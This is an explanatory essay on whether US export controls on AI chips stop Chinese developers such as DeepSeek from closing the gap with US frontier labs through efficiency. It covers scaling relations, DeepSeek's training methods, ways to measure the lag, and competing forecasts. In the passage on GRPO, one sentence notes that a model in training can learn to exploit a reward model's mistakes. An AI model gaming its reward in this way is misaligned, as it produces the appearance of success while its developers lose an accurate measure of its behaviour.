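# Whether compute limits cap Chinese catch-up through efficiency at the AI frontier

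## Compute, efficiency and what it means to lag

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models, but with very unequal amounts of compute, the processing used to train, test and run AI models. Analysts measure compute in arithmetic operations or in equivalents of a standard chip. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers have still stayed fairly close, most famously when DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models around the start of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

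Analysts disagree about whether Chinese developers can keep catching up through efficiency. Some expect better methods to make up for the shortage of chips. Others expect the shortage to keep Chinese developers behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date, or to widen the gap.

### The developers

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, publishes its models with detailed accounts of how it trained them. Moonshot, a start-up, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao models. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters.

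In the United States, OpenAI makes the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes Grok. Meta became known in AI for its open-weight Llama models. Most of the top American models are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's service or a cloud partner.

US tech companies have far more money to spend than their Chinese competitors. In testimony to a US House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone. He named limited capital, along with export controls, as a reason Chinese start-ups are short of compute.

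### What developers use compute for

A final training run produces the model that a company releases. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large dataset, and continues with post-training, which consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error against a score). In research experiments before the final run, researchers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that the company never releases. Inference means running a finished model to produce answers.

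Final training runs get most of the public attention but only a small part of the research money. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the split for three companies, drawing on the share prospectuses of two of them. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on the final runs of released models. The figure was 12.3% of $216 million for Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax, a smaller Chinese developer. Because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the operations performed than of the spending.

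Inference is also a large expense. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so inference was about two fifths of the total.

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a developer with less compute finds it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users. It also has to trade these off against each other, since a chip serving users can't run experiments at the same time. The size of one published training run is therefore a poor guide to what a developer can do overall.

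### Why more training compute has meant better models

More compute lets developers train larger models on more data, and such models have performed better across a wide range of tasks. Developers have therefore scaled up their largest training runs, whose compute has grown about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The returns follow a regular pattern. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using their results on 38 benchmarks (standardized tests for AI models). They then related capability to training compute with a simple equation:

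C = k · log F + b

C is the model's capability, and F is the number of operations used to train it. The constant k sets how much capability a given multiplication of compute adds, and b is the quality of the training methods. Because capability grows with the logarithm of compute, going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds as much capability as going from 10 to 100. Each further step takes ten times as much compute as the one before, so the capability gap between two competitors depends on the ratio of their compute rather than the difference.

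Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold from the top model at the start of that period to the top model at the end. The estimate depends on those two models, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently by OpenAI's own standards. The data also stop early in the era of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Away from the frontier, however, the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell by a factor of 50.

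### Efficiency and effective compute

The second finding concerns algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given capability. If a new method gets the same result with half the operations, efficiency has doubled. A developer's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency, and this product should predict how good its model will be.

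| | Physical compute | Efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Lab B | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Lab A, once it has learned Lab B's methods | 10 | 5 | 50 |

Lab B has a fifth of Lab A's chips but uses them five times as efficiently, so it should train an equally good model. If both labs then adopt a method that doubles their efficiency, each goes from 10 to 20 units of effective compute and they remain level. But if Lab A learns what Lab B knows, it pulls ahead by five to one, matching its lead in chips. A developer short of chips therefore gains on its rival only from efficiency that the rival lacks. Epoch AI similarly points out that a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold when both sides benefit equally from the same technique.

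Shared efficiency gains still help a developer that is behind. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an "access effect", in which better methods bring an existing capability within reach of developers with smaller budgets, from a "performance effect", in which the same methods let every developer get more from the budget it already has. In the paper's illustration, the biggest investor reaches a new capability first, and a developer with a moderate budget reaches it later, once methods have improved further. By then the biggest investor has moved well beyond it. Steady efficiency gains can therefore spread every capability quickly without anyone catching the leader.

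The speed of that improvement is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a roughly sixfold fall each year in the training compute needed for a given capability, but their range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an earlier estimate of two- to sixfold.

Treating efficiency as a single multiplier is also a simplification, because some methods give larger gains at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that all the innovations in its experiments together gave a gain of about 7.9 times at a very small scale. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives a gain of 352 times from a single change, the move from an older network design called the LSTM to the transformer used in today's language models. That is a long extrapolation, but if it is even roughly right, a developer with few chips may never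 see the full value of a method it invented, and a rival with more chips may gain more by copying it.

### US chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips, including the H100 from Nvidia, the dominant supplier. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links to neighboring chips, and DeepSeek trained on it. The department restricted the H800 as well in 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip whose fast memory suits inference. By May 2025 the department had restricted the H20 too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), but in August it approved sales on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. By then Beijing had reportedly barred Chinese companies from buying the chip, as GPS Daily's *The US China chip war in dates*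 recounts. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and a rule of January 2026 eased the licensing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the department approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, but the records behind EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) marked all of them as not yet shipped. In July 2026 a senior Commerce official told Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, remained off limits. The main Chinese alternative to these chips is Ascend, Huawei's line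 of AI chips.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centers abroad, the subject of a further US rule in November 2026.

### Two ways to count a lag

A lag is the time by which one country's best model trails the other's. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two ways of measuring it. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current capability. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. Most published figures are backward-looking, because anyone can work them out from past releases, while a forward-looking figure is a forecast.

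The backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ for the same pair of models. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each release their best model on July 1, and the American one is better. The first American model as good as the new Chinese one came out on January 1, so the backward-looking lag is six months. The first Chinese model as good as July's American one comes out on May 1 of the following year, so the forward-looking lag is ten months.

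The two lags are equal only when the follower's future pace matches the leader's past pace. Suppose the American model is 10 points ahead on some capability scale. If American models had been gaining 20 points a year, the backward-looking lag is six months. If Chinese models gain 12 points a year, the forward-looking lag is ten months. When the leader is pulling away, this shows up earlier in the forward-looking lag than in the backward-looking one.

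scaling01 estimated both kinds of lag after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The backward-looking lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months, the ages of the two American models that K3 scored between on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks. For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 extended past trends to estimate when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had announced in April. Moonshot's own trend gave 8.6 months from that announcement, and the trend for Chinese models as a whole gave 11. The exact months deserve little weight, because scaling01 estimated the index scores for both K3 and Mythos Preview and straight trend lines are a crude forecasting tool, but the forward-looking lag was still roughly twice the backward-looking one.

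Commentators often conflate parity on released models with parity at the frontier, which includes models that leading developers use only internally or share with a few partners. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the public heard of it, and its April launch was restricted. A Chinese model could therefore have equaled every American model on general sale that spring and still have trailed the best one in existence. The public lag can even shrink without any progress in China if American developers hold back their strongest models, as scaling01 suspected they were doing in mid-2026. Chinese developers may hold models back as well, but scaling01 judged that American developers test theirs far more thoroughly for safety before release, which could add about a month to the true lag.

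### Three possible answers

Whether the lag shrinks, holds roughly steady or grows over the coming years depends largely on the ratio of US to Chinese effective compute, which reflects both the compute ratio (US compute divided by Chinese compute) and any difference in efficiency. The compute ratio varies with what one counts. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in the United States in 2025 and 14% in China, a ratio of a little over five to one by location. Counting by company gives a wider gap. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's figures.

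If American developers had ten times as much compute as Chinese developers, but Chinese methods were twice as efficient, the effective ratio would be five. The lag should shrink if this ratio falls, either because China obtains or makes chips faster than American developers add them, or because Chinese developers find efficiencies that their rivals cannot quickly copy. If both sides add chips at the same rate and keep learning from each other's ideas, the lag should stay about the same. It should grow if American data centers expand faster than China's supply of chips. Epoch AI adds that the lag could grow even at a fixed compute ratio, because developers with more compute can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research.

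## The case that efficiency can close the gap

Many Chinese developers and outside analysts think better methods can make up for missing chips, and some add that the shortage pushes developers to find those methods. Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst at Futurum Group, said that Chinese labs had less compute and therefore found more efficient ways to process long texts "instead of just throwing more compute at an inefficient technique", as he believes US labs did at first (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). DeepSeek's engineers similarly wrote in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) that designing models around the available hardware was "leveling the playing field for smaller teams".

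Others point to how much the gap has already narrowed. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University said China was two to three years behind in large models before DeepSeek's breakthrough and has been two to three months behind since. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Its analyst Robert Lea said the speed of the catch-up raised questions about how long the US lead could last. DeepSeek's own estimate, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is more cautious than Zhang's and places the company's best model three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), which noted that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had slipped from third to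 ninth in one ranking within about two months.

A more modest version of the case is that Chinese developers could win much of the market on price without reaching the frontier. Ameya Kanitkar, cofounder of the AI measurement company Larridin, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models perform "reasonably well" on about 75% of the engineering tasks his company tracks, at a fifth of the cost of US models. He said US models are still better at the most complex tasks.

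### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 after training it on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version with slower links between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the cost of the training run, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
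| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated that the total left out earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out salaries, because it covers only chip rental. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final training runs made up 9.6% to 22.6% of spending on R&D compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its research compute would have cost about $25 million to $58 million, still a small fraction of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. US agencies alleged in September 2026 that distillation had let DeepSeek understate the cost, and China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

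Existing theory can account for how little compute DeepSeek used to train V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard scaling formulas to a model of V3's design and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, a little less than DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek saved compute by combining known methods and executing them well, so V3 is poor evidence that scaling laws have stopped holding.

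In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3's base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps of 512 sampled answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in all. Because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, DeepSeek added thousands of example conversations and further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for R1.

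### How the savings work

The largest saving in V3 comes from its mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead divides much of each layer into many small networks, or experts, and a routing step sends each token only to the experts that score highest for it. V3 sends each token to eight experts chosen this way and one that all tokens share. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, under 6%, on any one token.

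This design saves arithmetic, but all 671 billion parameters still have to be stored in memory, and chips must keep sending tokens to experts on other chips. On DeepSeek's H800s, this communication would have taken about as long as the computation, so DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the two to run at the same time and sent each token to at most four servers.

A second group of savings comes from attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the tokens before it. To avoid repeating work, the model stores a "key" and a "value", two lists of numbers, for every earlier token. This store, called the cache, takes up a lot of memory when the text is long. V3 instead stores one compressed list per token and derives the keys and values from it. At the sizes Zhao and colleagues give, the cache for a text of 128,000 tokens takes about 9 gigabytes, compared with 66 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

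Compression shrinks the cache, but the model still compares each token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the work. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company introduced sparse attention to reduce it:

1. A small "indexer" quickly scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one.
2. The model selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
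3. The main attention step uses only those tokens.

For a text of length L, the computation in the main step now grows with L × 2,048 instead of L². At the end of a 128,000-token text, that step covers about one in 62 of the earlier tokens. The indexer still processes all of them, but with much less computation. DeepSeek converted an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, by training it on about 946 billion more tokens, and saw no substantial loss of quality.

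V4 combines compression with selection. Some of its layers merge each short run of tokens into one cache entry and then use only the most relevant entries. Others merge much longer runs and use all of the resulting entries. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that compresses the cache further.

Low-precision arithmetic also saves compute. Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's heavy calculations. Chips process 8-bit numbers faster and need less memory for them. However, 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values, and one unusually large number can spoil the accuracy of all the others that share its scale. DeepSeek therefore gave each small block of numbers its own scale. It also moved running totals to higher precision at short intervals, because the H800 kept only about 14 bits of them. In tests on two smaller models,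 each trained on about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit version's.

The last saving comes from reinforcement learning. The standard method, PPO, trains a second network alongside the model to estimate how well an answer is likely to score. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, has no such network. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the training program compares each answer's score with the group's average:

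advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four of 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct answers more likely. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek also replaced the usual neural reward model with simple checks, such as comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the program. Neural reward models take a lot of compute to retrain, and the model being trained can learn to exploit their mistakes. R1's training still needed them for general tasks such as writing, which have no simple check.

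| Technique | Saving DeepSeek reported | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (V3) | 250 billion operations per training token, down from 2,448 billion | Llama 405B, a dense model |
| Compressed attention (V3) | 70 KB of cache per token, down from 516 KB | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Sparse attention (V3.2) | Main attention work grows with L × 2,048 instead of L² | V3.1-Terminus |
| Compressed and sparse attention (V4-Pro) | 73% fewer operations per token and a 90% smaller cache, at a million tokens | V3.2 |
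| 8-bit arithmetic (V3) | Up to double the speed of the main calculations, in theory | 16-bit arithmetic |
| GRPO (R1) | Simpler training that uses fewer resources | PPO |

Multiplying these savings together would be a mistake because they apply to different resources. The V4 figures are for running a finished model on extremely long texts, and the benefit is smaller on short ones. The size of the saving also depends on the baseline. V3 needs about 90% fewer operations per token than Llama 405B, but only 37% fewer than a dense 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which Zhao and colleagues also list.

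More efficient inference can also help with training, since reinforcement learning requires a model to write millions of answers. DeepSeek has used some of its savings to do more reinforcement learning. Post-training took 0.2% of the chip-hours in V3's published budget, but for V3.2 the post-training budget was more than 10% of the pretraining cost.

### Does scarcity breed invention?

V3 is good evidence that a shortage can direct engineers' attention. Export rules had left DeepSeek with H800 chips, which had slow links between them, and much of V3's engineering dealt with those links. For V4, the company merged communication and computation into a single program, which ran typical inference work 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions that kept them separate. DeepSeek's software had made the H800's handicap much less important, and the company then advised chipmakers that faster links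 bring diminishing returns beyond a certain balance between link speed and computing speed.

It is harder to show that Chinese developers are better off, or even no worse off, for having fewer chips. Google researchers had built large mixture-of-experts models years before the controls, so the design was not a response to them. Burke's comparison with US labs is difficult to check because those labs keep most of their methods secret and may have found similar savings. Researchers also need chips to test new ideas, so a shortage slows the search for efficiency too.

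In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek itself named too little compute in post-training as one of three reasons the gap between closed and open models appeared to be widening. The other two were inefficient attention and weaker performance as agents. DeepSeek presented V3.2 as a remedy for all three, though part of that remedy was to use more compute. It reported that a high-compute variant matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro at reasoning.

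### Diminishing returns and "meek models"

A theoretical argument suggests that large differences in compute will eventually matter little. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compared a developer with a growing training budget to a "meek" one whose budget stays at $1,000. They measured performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token, and used a standard formula for how loss depends on training compute C:

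L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The first term shrinks more and more slowly as compute grows, and the loss never falls below 1.7. Each year, cheaper hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms multiply their effective compute by 2.8. Together these raise the meek developer's effective compute almost fourfold a year. The large developer also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold.

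With these numbers, the gap in loss widens for a little over three years and then closes, even as the budgets move ever further apart:

| Year | Meek budget | Large budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | $1,000 | $46,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $1,000 | $200 billion | 0.03 |

The large developer gets close to the floor first and has little left to gain, while the small one keeps improving. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that money may not be a lasting advantage and that restricting compute may not keep frontier capabilities scarce. Chinese developers should do even better than the small developer in this model, since their budgets are far larger than $1,000 and are growing.

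The argument's three main assumptions are that loss captures the capabilities people care about, that all developers share algorithmic progress, and that models keep learning from a fixed body of human text. The authors doubted that the result applies to reinforcement learning and artificial training data, where models can learn things that human text does not contain. They also made an exception for competitive settings, where a small edge can decide who wins.

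Their evidence was mixed. Models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best models on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. But this comparison concerns the cost of running models, and a cheap model may come from a developer with a huge training budget. To compare training budgets, they had to use parameter count as a rough substitute for compute. They called those data inconclusive, with the gap apparently constant or growing.

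*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors include all three from the original paper, showed that convergence depends on how performance is measured. On any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%, developers converge in the long run. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) illustrates this near the top of MMLU-Pro, where its fitted curve gives only one or two percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On measures without an upper limit, the gap usually persists or grows. These include capability scales that rise with the logarithm of compute, like the one Ho and colleagues built.

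The same models can converge on one measure while diverging on another. Suppose a model fails at each step of a long task with probability ε. The longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. A model that fails on 1% of steps can manage about 69 steps, while one that fails on 0.1% can manage about 690. Their accuracy per step differs by less than one percentage point, but the second model can handle tasks ten times as long. A 3% gap on a ranking could therefore correspond to a large difference in how much work the models can do unsupervised.

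A follower's loss can converge with the leader's even as the follower falls further behind in years. In the original model, the meek developer reaches the large developer's year-10 performance only in year 19, and its lag grows by about 11 months every year. A Chinese developer whose budget grew as fast as its American rivals' would have a constant lag.

The argument therefore gives good reason to expect Chinese developers to reach any fixed level of capability eventually, but not to expect them to reach the frontier. Fogelson and colleagues similarly concluded that export controls delay catch-up on capabilities with a natural ceiling and can sustain a lasting gap on those without one.

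### The follower's advantage

A developer that is behind can also save compute by learning from the leader's experience. Most research compute goes to work other than the final training run, and some of that work leads only to dead ends. Suppose a leader uses 10 units of compute for its final run and 90 for everything else. A follower that knows which approach works, and so can skip two thirds of the other work, needs 40 units instead of 100. The real saving is uncertain, partly because a follower can't skip jobs such as generating its own training data.

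DeepSeek has used many ideas that others had already tested. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, before DeepSeek's R1. That release showed competitors that training models to reason at length was worth the effort, even though OpenAI kept its method secret. For V3, DeepSeek adapted a previously published method for predicting several tokens at once. V4 uses Muon, a training algorithm developed outside DeepSeek, and an adjustment to attention for which DeepSeek credited OpenAI among others.

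Published failures also help followers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, traces the path from GRPO to R1 and notes that DeepSeek's first R1 paper described two early attempts that failed. Anyone who read that paper could avoid repeating them.

This advantage weakens as the follower gets closer, because fewer proven ideas remain to copy, and it disappears at the frontier. In China Daily, Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, said that China still trails in original innovation, and the Tsinghua computer scientist Tang Jie said it needs more breakthroughs of its own rather than improvements to existing approaches.

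### Can US developers use the same savings?

The most serious objection to the efficiency case is that DeepSeek publishes its methods and models, so US developers can apply the same techniques to many more chips. An efficiency gain that both sides share leaves the ratio of their effective compute unchanged, as in the example of Lab A and Lab B.

One reply is that adoption takes time, so a developer that keeps finding new ways to save compute may stay a few months ahead on efficiency even if its rivals copy each one. To close the capability gap, though, that lead would have to be as large as its rivals' advantage in chips. DeepSeek's papers report large reductions in compute compared with older dense models or DeepSeek's own previous ones, but these comparisons don't show how efficient the best closed American models are.

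Another reply is that some of the savings help developers with restricted chips more. US developers would gain less from DeepSeek's ways of coping with slow links between chips, since their own chips have faster links. But this kind of saving mainly helps an H800 perform more like an H100, without giving its owner an advantage over someone who has H100s.

Zhao and colleagues' own calculations show that better hardware could still make a model much faster. They estimated how fast a model like V3 could answer a single user if communication between chips were the only limit. The ceiling was 67 tokens a second with a standard 400-gigabit network and about 1,200 with Nvidia's GB200 system, part of the Blackwell generation that US rules keep out of China. Both figures are theoretical, but they assume the same software design, so the difference comes entirely from the hardware.

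Chinese developers publish many of their methods, while the leading US companies publish few, so US companies can learn more from Chinese discoveries than the reverse. Fogelson and colleagues noted that secret methods could make smaller developers catch up much more slowly. Chinese companies could keep their best methods secret too, but they would lose some of the outside testing and improvement that open release brings.

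## The case that compute limits preserve or widen the gap

US developers should stay ahead if they can apply Chinese efficiency methods to many more chips. Analysts who hold this view disagree about how large the lead will be and whether it will grow. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts that China will trail by a steady three to six months through 2028. Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), concluded that the gap "should widen" if technical trends hold and export controls increasingly hinder China. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), compute policy researcher Lennart Heim argued that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that total compute would matter more than having the best model.

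### Why the lag might stay at a few months

AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and it expected those shares to last through 2027. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as US companies in 2025, and the group thought export controls made their compute about 60% more expensive. Together, those figures imply that US companies were adding about 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese companies, which is more than the existing five-to-one ratio and would slowly widen the gap.

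The group still expected a lag of only months, because the lag depends on the compute in a single project and many US companies share the American total. It estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In its scenario, China starts pooling compute in 2026 and puts 10% of the world's total into one national project, while the leading US company has 15–20%, only one and a half to two times as much.

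In mid-2026, however, Chinese developers were still competing for chips. Huawei had allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek and more to larger internet companies, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of leaked minutes from DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors. Without a national project, the group's reasoning implies a lag longer than three to six months.

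AI Futures Project concluded that two to four times as much talent would barely help China, after some readers objected that its forecast ignored the country's large supply of engineers. The group argued that ideas leak quickly between companies, that the US was probably ahead on algorithms, and that researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model of automated research, a thousandfold increase in top researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold, because compute becomes the bottleneck.

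That conclusion may be too strong. If each doubling of researchers raised the pace by the same percentage, the group's figures would imply an increase of about 38% per doubling, so four times as many researchers would nearly double the pace. The group also doubted that China had such an advantage, because US companies recruit worldwide.

### Matching one model with less total compute

Heim compared compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make as many units or try as many new designs. In the same way, China can put enough chips into one important training run, but it has far fewer left for everything else.

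Heim gave the United States 77% of total compute and China 12%. Suppose a frontier training run takes 3% of the world's compute:

| | Share of world compute | Part needed for the run | Left for other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 77% | 4% of its compute | 74% |
| China | 12% | 25% of its compute | 9% |

If the run grew to 9% of the world's compute and national shares stayed the same, it would use three quarters of China's compute but only about an eighth of America's. Heim thought the controls might "bite harder" as training clusters grew. He estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, use more energy and require more difficult engineering.

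RAND's article also compares AI systems to remote employees. The number a country can run depends on its compute, so Heim thought the US could run roughly ten times as many as China, including for AI research. His own percentages give a ratio closer to six. Even at that ratio, China could have an equally good model and get much less work out of it.

Heim's prediction of matching models in 2025 was somewhat optimistic. In December that year, DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that its model was comparable to GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks but still worse than frontier models at complex tasks.

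### How better methods help both sides

Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown, who distinguished the access and performance effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, described performance as a function of investment:

p = f(i)

Here i is the money a developer invests in training compute, and p is the performance of the resulting model. The function f improves over time because chips can do the same computation for less money and algorithms need less computation for the same performance.

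The access effect, which brings old capabilities within a follower's reach, can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The leader can use the same improvements to reach new capabilities, which is called the performance effect.

Suppose a US developer has 100 units of compute and a Chinese developer has 20. They use the same methods, whose efficiency triples every year. Capability A takes 100 units of effective compute, B takes 300, C takes 900 and D takes 2,700.

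| Year | US effective compute | US capabilities | Chinese effective compute | Chinese capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | A | 20 | None |
| 1 | 300 | A, B | 60 | None |
| 2 | 900 | A, B, C | 180 | A |
| 3 | 2,700 | A, B, C, D | 540 | A, B |

The access effect lets the Chinese developer reach A in year 2 and B in year 3. By then, the performance effect has let the US developer reach C and D, and the US developer still has five times as much effective compute.

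In this example, neither developer buys more chips. If the US developer also doubled its physical compute every year while the Chinese developer's stayed at 20 units, the ratio would reach 40 to one by year 3. The largest investors have historically raised their spending fastest. OpenAI's training cost rose from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to reportedly at most $100 million for GPT-4.

A follower can get around this pattern if the leader publishes its model's parameters or a spy steals them. Publication gives Chinese developers little help at the frontier, because the best US models are mostly closed. Chinese developers can still train on those models' outputs, a shortcut the example leaves out.

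### Fewer experiments and smaller reinforcement-learning runs

Egan expected the gap to widen because the uses of compute reinforce one another. Experiments lead to better training methods, which produce better models. Developers can use those models to generate training data and help design the next generation. A developer with more compute can do more at every stage, and Egan thought this cycle would make it increasingly hard for other countries to catch up.

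If each test of a new training idea takes one unit of compute and one idea in 20 works, a lab with 100 units should find five useful ideas and a lab with 20 units should find one. The real difference is probably smaller, because researchers test their most promising ideas first and the smaller lab can learn from published work. But the larger lab can also run tests at larger scale, where some methods behave differently.

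According to TMTPost's *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题*, a Chinese commentary on the compute shortage, US companies have enough compute to complete more than ten rounds of model experiments a year. The commentary cites Elon Musk's claim that xAI was training seven models at once, the largest with 10 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk reported from the investor meeting that DeepSeek's researchers can spend about half their time on projects they choose, but only when compute is available.

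A compute shortage also limits reinforcement learning, since a developer with fewer chips has to make fewer attempts at each task or train on fewer kinds of task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* shows why variety matters. The model did not improve on three tool-use benchmarks when DeepSeek limited this training to code and search, but its scores rose substantially when the training covered a wide range of artificial tasks.

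DeepSeek also acknowledged that V3.2 typically needs more tokens than models like Gemini 3.0 Pro to produce answers of the same quality. This offsets some of the compute saved by its efficient design. If a model uses half as much compute per token but needs twice as many tokens, each attempt uses as much compute as before. The extra tokens also increase the compute needed to run the finished model.

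### Less capacity to serve users

In January 2026, Lin Junyang (also known as Justin Lin), then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said Alibaba was "stretched thin" because delivering its services took most of its compute, while OpenAI could devote a massive amount to next-generation research (Business Today, 2026). Smaller developers may face an even harder choice between serving users and doing research, since Alibaba is one of China's richest technology companies.

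A developer that turns customers away also loses revenue it could have spent on chips, and it sees fewer of the real tasks on which its model fails. Engineers can use those failures to decide what to improve. A developer with an open-weight model may still learn something from outside users who run the model on their own chips.

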